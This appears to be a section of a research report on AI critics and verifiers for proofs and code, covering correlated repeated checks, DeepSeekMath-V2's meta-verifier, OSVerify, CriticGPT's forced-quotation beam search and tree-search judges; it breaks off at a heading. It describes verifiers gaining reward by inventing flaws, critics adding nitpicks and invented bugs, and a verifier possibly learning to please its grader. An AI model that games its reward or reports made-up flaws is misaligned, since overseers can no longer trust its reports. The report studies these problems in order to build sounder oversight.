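Requiring all three checks to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but rejects more than a quarter of the valid claims. Taking the majority of 15 checks per claim avoids this trade-off but requires 120 checks per answer.

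False alarms also matter when the answer is flawed. Suppose one of the eight claims is valid. With a single check per claim, the checker accepts on average 0.9 valid claims and 1.4 invalid ones. The verdict that the answer is flawed will usually be right, since any accepted claim counts against the answer, but a person trying to fix the answer will read more false claims than true ones.

### Why checks by one model are not independent

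The table assumes that every check is equally likely to pass any invalid claim. In practice, the likelihood varies from claim to claim, because repeated checks can share a misunderstanding, just as repeated critiques can. When they do, repeating the check gives a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to accept the claim, but no new evidence about whether the claim is true.

Suppose the checker always accepts one in ten invalid claims and accepts each of the others 11% of the time. A single check still passes 20% of invalid claims overall, but a majority of three passes 13%, and the chance of a false alarm in eight claims is 67% instead of 58%. More checks can't bring that chance below 57%, because the claims that always pass cause a false alarm that often by themselves (1 − 0.9^8).

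Real verifiers can be much less independent than this. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. A single run accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs (0.814^8), but they accepted 79.4%. The runs evidently rejected almost the same valid proofs each time.

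Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. They convert n judges with an average error correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main panel had ten judges, from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Even retraining the same base model with a different random seed left a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, at which three checks count as about 1.7 independent ones.

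Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. So independence is only part of what makes a good panel. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine judges, which was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Both studies concern judgements of whole responses or labels, so judges' errors may be correlated to a different degree when they check specific claims of error. A narrow claim gives a checker less to misread, but a plausible false claim could mislead every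 model in the same way.

### Training a verifier to report real flaws

A verifier can also reach the right verdict by inventing a flaw, and ordinary training can encourage this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to verify proofs of competition problems. The verifier summarised any issues it found and then gave the proof a score: 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs in the same way. As long as the verifier kept to the required format, its reward was

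1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This reward does not depend on the issues the verifier reports. If a proof deserved 0 because it omitted a case, a verifier could give it 0 for a nonexistent algebra mistake and still earn the full reward.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the issues in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. It learned from experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. They instructed it to give an analysis 0 if all the claimed issues are wrong, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all the issues are real, the score fits them and the wording is accurate. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so inventing issues lowered its reward.

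The meta-verifier does not penalise missed flaws. Under its instructions, it must treat an analysis that reports no defects as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the original score reward discourages the verifier from missing flaws.

With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. This suggests that the verifier didn't improve just by raising fewer objections. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after training would be better evidence.

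The researchers later used the two models to label new proofs automatically, in four steps:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports issues m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
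4. If no analysis contains a legitimate issue, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The paper does not give the values of n, m and k. As an invented example, suppose n = 8, m = 3 and k = 2, and three of the eight analyses give the proof a 0. If the meta-verifier confirms two of them, the proof gets a 0. If it confirms only one, the proof is sent to an expert or dropped from the dataset. Requiring two protects a sound proof from a single false alarm that the meta-verifier wrongly confirms. Setting aside uncertain cases probably also makes the labels more accurate, though a tool that reviews a user's answer would have to report those cases as uncertain.

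This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure.

They do give numbers for a separate procedure that searches for proofs of the hardest problems. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revises the most promising proofs until one passes all 64 analyses or 16 rounds are up. Such a strict test is practical only if false alarms are very rare. If each analysis independently had a 1% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, the proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

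Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on labelling in *ScalePRM*. They ran a verifier 16 times on each solution to a mathematics problem and took a majority vote on every step. To test the labels, they marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single verification. Repeated checks can therefore be worth the extra computation even when they are correlated.

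Rahman and colleagues also compared voting on each step with voting only on the verdict for the whole solution. They trained models on the resulting labels and scored them on ProcessBench by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. Models trained on labels from a single verification scored 63.9, compared with 66.6 for votes on the whole solution and 67.5 for votes on steps. Most of the gain came from repeating the verification, and voting on steps added a little more.

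### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Verifiers fairly often give faulty reasons even when they correctly reject a proof. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* includes 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, with experts' analyses of the errors. Kong and colleagues gave each verifier one score for its verdict alone and another that also considered whether its reasons and the error location it gave agreed with the expert's. A language model given the expert's analysis made this comparison, and it matched human assessments 96.7% of the time.

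The table shows six of the eleven models. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with sound reasons | Share of these rejections with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 80% |
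| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 92% |

Requiring adequate reasons for each rejection lowered the share of invalid proofs handled correctly by an average of 12.3 percentage points across all eleven models, so roughly one correct rejection in five had inadequate reasons. Some may have been incomplete rather than invented, because a verifier could also lose credit for missing the error that the expert considered fatal. Claude's reasons were adequate most often, but it rejected only 38% of invalid proofs, so it may have objected only to the clearest errors.

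DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall result, scoring 65.1 on the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs when its reasons counted. Newer models may do better, but these results are recent enough that a correct verdict shouldn't be taken as proof of a correct critique.

Rewarding a verifier for its reasons can also improve its verdicts. When Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone, it rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When the reward also covered the reasons, using expert analyses as the reference, it rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more of the valid proofs. This supports the approach in DeepSeekMath-V2, although the test used only 94 proofs.

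Many false alarms are accurate observations about harmless features. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the benchmark, and the researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Checking only whether a claim is true would let many such objections through, so the check also has to cover whether the flaw matters.

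### OSVerify

OSVerify, which Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, asks both questions. The researchers designed it for situations where an AI system produces many candidate solutions, most of them wrong, and experts have time to read only a few. They use two rates to measure how well a verifier works:

- The false negative rate is the share of valid solutions that the verifier rejects.
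- The true negative rate is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects.

The method aims to maximize the true negative rate while keeping the false negative rate below a limit, such as 5%. It is called one-sided because only one kind of error has a limit. False negatives are limited because wrongly rejecting a rare valid solution could lose a discovery, whereas passing an invalid one only takes some of an expert's time.

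OSVerify first proposes errors at several levels of detail. It splits the solution into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is too simple to divide. Including the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces of text. For each piece, the model sees the problem and the full solution but concentrates on that piece, and it may list several errors or none. Looking at the whole text helps it notice problems such as a proof that answers the wrong question, while looking at a small piece helps it focus on individual steps.

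A validator then examines each proposed error separately, again with the full solution in view, and labels the error as not real, minor or substantial. The validator's instructions state that wrongly rejecting a solution is worse than missing an error. If the critic offers a counterexample, the validator must restate the claim under attack and check that the counterexample satisfies all of the claim's assumptions. The standard for a substantial error depends on the task. Leaving out a nontrivial argument is a substantial error in an olympiad solution, but it can be minor in an expert's proof sketch.

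The validator votes 16 times on each proposed error. An error's score is the share of votes that call it substantial, and the solution's score is the highest score of any of its errors. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

Nie and colleagues compared this with 16 votes on whether the whole solution was correct. They deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the verifier to solve reliably. The table gives the true negative rate for gpt-oss-120b with the false negative rate limited to 5%.

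| Test set | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

These differences would save experts a lot of reading. Suppose that 5% of candidates are valid (an invented figure) and the verifier rejects 5% of the valid ones. Based on the Putnam100 results, an expert would read about 13 candidates for every valid one under whole-solution voting, compared with about seven under OSVerify.

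The table's results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. The sets are also small. Hard2Verify has only 37 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows one wrongful rejection. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the threshold using 100 separate valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. To stay within the 5% limit, all 16 votes had to agree that an error was substantial. This strict threshold makes sense because a mistake about any one of many claims can cause a false alarm. Whole-solution voting couldn't reject anything at this limit, because even requiring a unanimous vote would have rejected too many valid solutions.

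Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its valid solutions are official ones written by people, while its invalid solutions all come from language models. The validator sees the full solution and was trained partly on Putnam data, so it may have learned to recognise the official style. This could explain why training helped a lot on Putnam100, only a little on FirstProof-Eval and not at all on Hard2Verify. The results on the last two are more convincing because models wrote both their valid and invalid solutions.

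Extra computation also helped OSVerify more than whole-solution voting. Raising the number of votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 left the true negative rate at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval and slightly lowered it on Putnam100, from 41.4% to 39.7%. With wrongful rejections limited to 10%, OSVerify's gains mostly ended after relatively few validation votes. With no wrongful rejections allowed, going from 10 to 30 validation votes on FirstProof-Eval raised its true negative rate from 38.7% to 56.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 13.6% to 52.3% for GPT-5 mini. Splitting solutions beyond the second level added little.

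OSVerify still did better than whole-solution voting for the same number of tokens, counting every stage from splitting to validation. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, with a 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of invalid solutions, while whole-solution voting rejected 41.4%. On Hard2Verify, the model proposed about 3.4 errors per solution, and checking them took roughly half of all the tokens.

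The validator can also check errors that other verifiers propose. Nie and colleagues tried this on Hard2Verify with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss the solution, and with PFBV, which checks a proof in self-contained blocks. At a 5% limit, validation raised the true negative rate from 78.8% to 84.6% for debate and from 89.6% to 94.4% for PFBV, compared with 84.7% for OSVerify. OSVerify's validator confirmed an error in nearly every solution where its own proposer had found one, so only a proposer with better coverage could raise its rate much further.

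In these benchmark tests, the same model normally proposed and validated the errors, which matters when asking whether the critic or the checker supplied the knowledge. For research mathematics, the team switched to frontier models. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that it reviewed, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived after corrections. In another case, Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper in which 12 rounds of review by Claude and GPT models had found no error. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. (Liu is a co-author of both OSVerify and the number theory paper.)

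These cases show that the method can find errors that specialists and strong models have missed. They provide less evidence about false alarms, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted claims about these papers were wrong. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist describes a similar arrangement and treats every reported flaw as a lead for a person to investigate, since the verifier also flags differences in convention and missing generality that the result doesn't need. The greater danger in that workflow is a faulty lemma that both the proof-writing model and the verifier accept, because no number of checks between them would expose it.

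## Searching while the critique is being written

Best-of-n sampling and checking both work with finished critiques. If a critic usually stops after two comments, most of its candidates will be that short, and neither selecting nor checking can add a comment the critic never wrote. Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which McAleese and colleagues used with CriticGPT, instead makes the critic keep adding comments and uses the reward model after each round to choose which critiques to extend.

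Beam search, a general method for generating text, keeps a few of the best candidates so far, extends each in several ways, keeps the best extensions and repeats. Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust this balance without training a new critic each time.

### How the search works

Three backticks open every quotation in a CriticGPT review, so appending them pushes the critic to copy out a passage and comment on it. The search proceeds as follows:

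1. Append the opening mark and sample four continuations. Each one runs until the critic produces its end token, so each is a complete critique and may contain several quotations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end token from both, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation. Append the opening mark again and sample four continuations of each.
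4. Keep the best two and repeat, for four rounds of sampling in total.
5. Choose the final critique from everything sampled in all four rounds.

CriticGPT's published samples end with a general remark that the issues above need to be fixed. The third step probably removes the last paragraph because further comments would read oddly after that remark.

The first round has a single starting point and yields four critiques. Each of the three later rounds starts from two critiques and yields eight. The total is therefore

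continuations × [critiques kept × (rounds − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The search requires the critic to quote a passage but lets it choose which one. This suits flaws confined to one place. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can spread over many lines, a case they did not investigate. Every candidate contains at least one quotation, so the search, like best-of-n, returns a critique even when the code is sound.

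### Choosing how long the critique should be

The reward model alone decides which critiques the search extends. The final choice adds a bonus for length:

final score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Here is an invented example with three critiques. The last three columns give the final score for different length modifiers, with the winner in bold.

| Reward-model score | Quoted passages | Modifier 0.1 | Modifier 0.2 | Modifier 0.4 |
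|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

Going from two passages to four lowers the reward-model score by 0.3, or 0.15 per passage, so the four-passage critique beats the two-passage one once the modifier exceeds 0.15. Going from four to six lowers the score by 0.3 per passage, so the six-passage critique wins only when the modifier exceeds 0.3. Some critiques can't win at any modifier value. For example, if the four-passage critique had a reward-model score of 0.5 instead of 0.7, it would always lose to one of the other two.

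Because the modifier only affects the last step, a user can run the search once and rank the same 28 critiques again with a different modifier. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, matched to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique lengths from the search. At these settings, critiques from the critic they had trained by reinforcement learning quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages, and ChatGPT's quoted four, five, six and seven. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the 50th percentile, so its critiques quote four passages on average.

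The bonus counts the passages a critique comments on, regardless of the comments' quality. A nitpick gets the same bonus as a comment that identifies a security hole, and only the reward model's score counts against the nitpick. One of the published reviews contains both kinds of comment. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name could get past the check, which is a real vulnerability. The review also objected that the function opens files only for reading and that it prints error messages, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the review overstated the severity of those issues.

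### What the search changed

The main test of the search used naturally occurring bugs. Contractors rated whether each critique missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug. Raising the length modifier made critiques more comprehensive but also added spurious claims, so no single setting was best. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because collecting a separate set of training data for each one was too expensive.

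They tested critics with and without the search:

| Critic | Trained by reinforcement learning to critique | Uses FSBS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | No | Many nitpicks and invented bugs |
| ChatGPT with search | No | Yes | More comprehensive, but never highly precise |
| CriticGPT, RL only | Yes | No | More precise, but sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT |
| CriticGPT | Yes | Yes | More comprehensive than RL only, with a wider choice of trade-offs than ChatGPT with search |

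McAleese and colleagues give two explanations for the third row, where the RL-only critic, though trained to find bugs, sometimes left out more of them than ChatGPT did. Training had made the critic more conservative, and it had received less compute than the production version of ChatGPT. When they compared it with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, the critic had higher precision and recall. They also found that the critic had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors inserted, which made it look weaker on natural bugs.

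With the search added, both critics generally caught a larger share of inserted bugs and wrote more comprehensive critiques of natural bugs. The second result is more reassuring because most of the reward model's training data on critiques came from code with inserted bugs.

Training and search together produced CriticGPT's 62.8% preference rate over human critiques. The 69% confidence interval is 60.5% to 65.1%, and a conventional 95% interval would be roughly 58% to 67%. McAleese and colleagues give no matching figure for the RL-only critic, so how much of this preference comes from the search is unknown. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement is a different result, the rate at which trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's on natural bugs.

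Contractors who edited CriticGPT reviews did better than any setting of the search, producing fewer spurious claims for a given level of comprehensiveness. They often deleted individual comments, whereas FSBS can only keep or drop whole critiques. A false claim in a first-round critique therefore stays in every critique that extends that one.

### Constraint, selection and training

FSBS combines a forced-quotation constraint with selection by a reward model. ChatGPT's weights are the same with and without the search, so the experiments show the combined effect of the constraint and the selection, but not the effect of either alone.

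McAleese and colleagues don't report a comparison with ordinary best-of-28, in which the same reward model would rank 28 unconstrained critiques, using roughly the same amount of compute. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the search beats simple sampling. They also don't report a version that forces quotations but chooses at random which critiques to extend, which would show how much of the gain comes from length alone.

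Most likely, the constraint makes critiques more comprehensive and selection limits the number of poor comments this adds. The RL-only critic tends to say little, and its critiques would probably stay short in ordinary best-of-28, although a length bonus would favor the longest of them. Forcing it to include a new quotation makes it say more. But the critic would otherwise have left out these extra comments, often with good reason, so they need to be selected from.

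Training matters most for precision. ChatGPT with search had the same kind of constraint and a reward model trained on human comparisons of critiques, yet it could not produce highly precise reviews. Its shortest setting still averaged four quoted passages, twice as many as the trained critic's. Even this comparison understates what training contributes, because every version of the search depended on the trained reward model.

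### Discarding good critiques too early

The 28 critiques in FSBS are less varied than 28 separate draws, because they all grow out of the first four. By the last round they may all share the same opening. Suppose the search chose which critiques to extend at random. After the second round, the two it keeps would come from the same first-round critique with probability 3/7. If they didn't, the same could happen after the third round. The probability that every last-round critique extends a single first-round critique is therefore

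1 − (4/7)² = 67%.

The chance that the last eight candidates share an opening is probably higher when a reward model chooses which critiques to extend, because extensions of a high-scoring critique tend to score well too. If that opening contains a false claim, all eight contain it. The final step limits the harm because it can still select a critique from an earlier round.

In theory, this kind of pruning can fail badly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example where beam search discards every good beginning by the halfway point unless the number of candidates it keeps grows exponentially with the length of the output. Even 128 candidates would be too few for a 16-step output. The example is deliberately difficult, and FSBS has only four rounds. FSBS also has an advantage over beam searches that score fragments, because it scores complete critiques, which its reward model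 learned to judge, but the best short critique isn't necessarily the best start for a long one.

A wider search can also find more candidates that the scorer overrates, which is the same over-optimization that affects best-of-n. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) gives an example from reasoning problems. At one step with 12 candidates, the search dropped the correct path for a wrong one that scored only 0.009 higher. When the scorer was a Qwen model's confidence in its own text, keeping four candidates instead of one raised the share of problems solved only from 71.3% to 71.4%.

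*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends beam search for hard questions with few samples and best-of-n for simpler tasks with many samples. For tree search, which explores and revisits many branches, it suggests a reward model that is at least 90% accurate. This advice is about answers, and critiques may be harder to score. In the 2022 experiment, two labelers agreed on only about 75% of comparisons between critiques, so a reward model trained on similar judgments would be unlikely to predict an individual labeler's choice 90% of the time.

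### Later searches

Many recent papers combine critiques with tree search, but most of them, including the three below, search for something other than the best critique of a given answer. *Dancing with Critiques* (2025) searches over the steps of an answer and uses critiques to decide which steps to pursue. *MMC* (2025) also searches over answers, finds the point where a wrong solution departs from a correct one, and has the model write a critique by comparing the two branches. The comparison makes the critique easier to write but requires a known correct answer, so the method is a way to produce training data. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) also uses tree search to build training examples for judges, including short and long lines of reasoning with and without errors.

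*TreeReview* (2025) comes closer. It reviews scientific papers by splitting broad questions into a tree of narrower ones. A second model answers the narrow questions first and combines those answers to answer the broader ones, adding follow-up questions where part of the paper needs a closer look. The answer at the root of the tree is the final review. Like a forced quotation, a narrow question directs the model to text it might have skipped. But TreeReview expands the tree with questions that seem worth asking, whereas FSBS extends the critiques that score highest.

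#### Tree search for judging code

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to isolate the effect of search. It splits the question of whether a program is correct into smaller checks, each covering one requirement. A path through the tree is a sequence of these checks. At the end of a path, the majority result of the checks and an overall judgement together determine a verdict.

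To decide which paths deserve a reward, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write test cases from the problem statement. The judging model then worked through the program line by line on each test, predicting the output without running the code. A path earned a reward if its verdict agreed with the outcome of this simulated run. The next path was then more likely to go through checks with a high value of

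Q/N + α √(ln N_parent / N),

where Q is the total reward of paths through that check, N is the number of such paths, N_parent is the number of paths through the step before it, and α is a constant. The first term favors checks that have done well and the second favors checks the search has rarely tried.

Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B on 100 competition problems from a benchmark called APPS.

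| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 41% |
| All the checks, decided by majority vote | 54% |
| Tree search, rewarding agreement among the model's own verdicts | 65% |
| Tree search, rewarding paths by the model's self-evaluation | 65% |
| Tree search, rewarding agreement with the simulated run | 78% |
| The same, with the model also helping to choose the next check | 80% |

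Splitting the judgement into checks added 13 percentage points, searching over them added 11, and a better reward for scoring the search results added another 13. The 11-point gain is some of the best available evidence that search improves on asking the same questions once and voting, though the comparison isn't clean because the tree search tried many paths and used more computation than the vote.

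The size of the gains also calls for caution. With 100 problems, the last improvement of two points amounts to two more correct verdicts. The starting accuracy of 41% was also unusually low, since a judge that always gave the more common verdict would be right at least half the time. The four other models that Wang and colleagues tested on these problems started at 56% to 65% and gained between 6 and 17 points from the full method. On an easier set of introductory problems, GPT-4o-mini improved only from 85.2% to 87.4%.

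These figures also don't show whether the search finds better explanations. When GPT-4o compared the reasoning of the DeepSeek version with that of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it rated the tree search more thorough in 64% of comparisons but better overall in only 46%. Searching with FSBS similarly makes critiques more thorough, but not every added point is worthwhile. Nobody checked whether the flaws named in the winning paths were the real ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about critiques in the strict sense.

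#### Forcing a closer look at each part

Work on proofs gives better evidence about the constraint. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models check each proof several times and rejected it as soon as any check reported an error. In one version, the model read the whole proof each time. In another, they cut the proof into chunks of a few lines and told the model to examine one chunk closely per check. No reward model selected among the results, so the difference between the versions comes from where the model had to look.

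Huang and colleagues found that checking a proof once, chunk by chunk, could detect errors better than reading the whole proof repeatedly with a similar amount of computation. The advantage depended on the dataset and on using small enough chunks. Small chunks also wasted computation on proofs with obvious errors, so they designed a third version that checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters. It stops at the first reported error, after at most seven checks. This version was the most accurate and the most efficient in all their tests.

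On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, the method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% (inferred from the published scores) to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. The baseline was a single check, so some of the gain must come from checking more often, but majority voting over repeated checks of the whole proof had almost no effect.

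Forcing the model to look harder for errors does much more harm with some models than with others. Huang and colleagues went through samples of proofs that the benchmark had marked as correct but the models had rejected, and judged for themselves whether the objections were valid.

| Model | Critical errors the benchmark had missed | Minor errors | Unfounded objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
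| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms were serious errors that the human graders had overlooked. For the small Qwen model, 18 of 20 were groundless. The samples are small, and the method's designers judged them, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. Forcing a critic to search can help a strong one find real flaws, but mostly makes a weak one invent them. FSBS probably behaves the same way, which would fit ChatGPT's inability to reach high precision even with the search.

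#### OpenAI's later code reviewer

OpenAI moved away from this design. Maja Trębacz, who proposed FSBS, later led the work in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment in practice. OpenAI's newer reviewer, part of the Codex coding system, can read the whole repository and run code. Developers use written instructions to adjust how much it reports, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many findings as possible.

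These instructions do the job of the length modifier, but the rule behind them is more sensible. Trębacz and colleagues want each finding to be worth the reader's time. If p is the probability that a finding is correct, its value is

p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding is worth reporting if its probability of being correct is above 15/70, or about 21%. A style remark that saves almost nothing isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly correct. FSBS would give the bug and the style remark the same bonus.

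The length modifier can only make a critique more comprehensive by also letting in more spurious claims. By contrast, GPT-5 both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Special training for code review improved the results further.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could spend on each change. A small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code was enough to catch a large share of the serious issues that people had confirmed. A larger budget mainly improved calibration and reduced false alarms, whereas in FSBS extra samples mainly make the reviews longer. But the test by Trębacz and colleagues contained only issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and a person had verified, so a new bug found with a larger budget would not have counted.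 Cutting the budget hurt performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people.

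## Measuring how much of the gap is closed

Drawing more critiques and choosing well among them should bring C, the quality of the answers picked with the help of critiques, closer to D, the quality of the answers the discriminator picks. One way to express the progress is

share closed = (C with n critiques − C with one critique) / (D − C with one critique).

This report introduces the ratio for convenience. It is not an established measure, and none of the papers below reports it. As an invented example, suppose the discriminator has a win rate of 0.60, and critiques have a win rate of 0.55 with one critique per answer and 0.575 with eight. The gap was 0.05 and the extra critiques added 0.025, so they closed half of the gap. Where answers are either right or wrong, accuracies give the same share as win rates, because each difference in win rate is half the difference in accuracy, and the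 factor of one half cancels in the ratio.

The ratio is unstable when the gap is small. In the table, C still rises from 0.55 to 0.575, and only the estimate of D changes.

| Measured D | Gap with one critique | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.07 | 36% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.58 | 0.03 | 83% |
| 0.57 | 0.02 | 125% |
| 0.55 | 0 | Undefined |
| 0.54 | −0.01 | −250% |

Errors of this size are easy to make. A win rate near 0.6 based on 400 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.025, so the difference between two independently measured rates has a standard error of about 0.035. A measured gap of 0.05 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.12. Reducing the standard error of the gap to 0.01 would take nearly 5,000 comparisons for each rate. Using the same answers for D and C cancels some of the noise, but anyone who reports a share should also report the three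 values behind it, with their uncertainty.

### Five ways to use critiques

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues come closest to measuring what share of the gap is closed. On topic-based summarization, they varied how many critiques the model wrote for each answer and who judged them.

| Measure | Critiques written per answer | What decides between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | A human judges the critique's validity and severity |
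| C8 | 8 | A human judges only the critique with the highest helpfulness score |
| Ch8 | 8 | A human judges all eight, and the most severe valid one counts |
| Cm | 1 | The critique's helpfulness score |
| Cm8 | 8 | The highest helpfulness score among the eight |

C8 did better than C, and Ch8 did better than C8, but Ch8 still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. Drawing eight critiques therefore appears to have closed only part of the gap.

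The paper gives these results only as plots, so nothing more exact is possible. The measurements are also noisy. The error bars cover just one standard error in each direction, so two results can look clearly separate when their difference is within the usual margin of error. Dividing one small difference read off a plot by another wouldn't give a trustworthy estimate of the share of the gap closed.

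The comparison is still useful because it separates two reasons why a gap might remain. Suppose, in the invented example, that C8 is 0.575 and Ch8 is 0.59. Keeping only the top-ranked critique then closes 50% of the gap, while showing all eight closes 80%. A better selector could recover most of that difference of 30 percentage points. No selector could close the last 20, because the human has already seen everything the model wrote. Closing them would take more critiques or a better critic, unless the discriminator's remaining advantage comes from something other than detecting flaws.

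C8 also requires less human work than Ch8. For a choice between two answers, the model writes 16 critiques in both cases, but the human reads two for C8 and all 16 for Ch8. C8 therefore improves on C without giving the human more to read.

The share of the gap closed may also depend on N, the number of answers to choose from. When Saunders and colleagues let the discriminator choose from more answers, its gains seemed to grow slightly with model size, but the gains from choosing by critiques did not. For a large model, the gap could therefore be wider with eight answers than with two, and a share measured on pairs might not hold for larger N.

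### Leaving out the human

Cm and Cm8 make C more like D, since the model now has to judge its own critiques. The results were confusing. Cm was about as good as C, which suggests that the helpfulness score could stand in for a human when there was one critique to judge. But Cm8 was not clearly better than Cm. (The caption to the plot is more positive and says that taking the best critique seems to help for large models. The text says only that more critiques do not seem clearly useful.)

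Nitpicks may be the reason, since eight draws are likely to include one that scores well even when the answer is good. Among the published samples, the summary of Mike Pompeo's views had a critiqueability score of 0.510, and its best critique, about the misspelling, scored 0.730 for helpfulness. The answer about the story with an eighth day had a lower critiqueability score, 0.364, but one of its critiques scored 0.790. Ranking these two answers by their best critique would reverse the discriminator's ranking. The experiment would never have compared them, because they answer different questions, but the same reversal can happen with two answers to one question. Saunders and colleagues note that Cm8 relies on helpfulness scores being comparable across answers.

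### Honest and misleading answers

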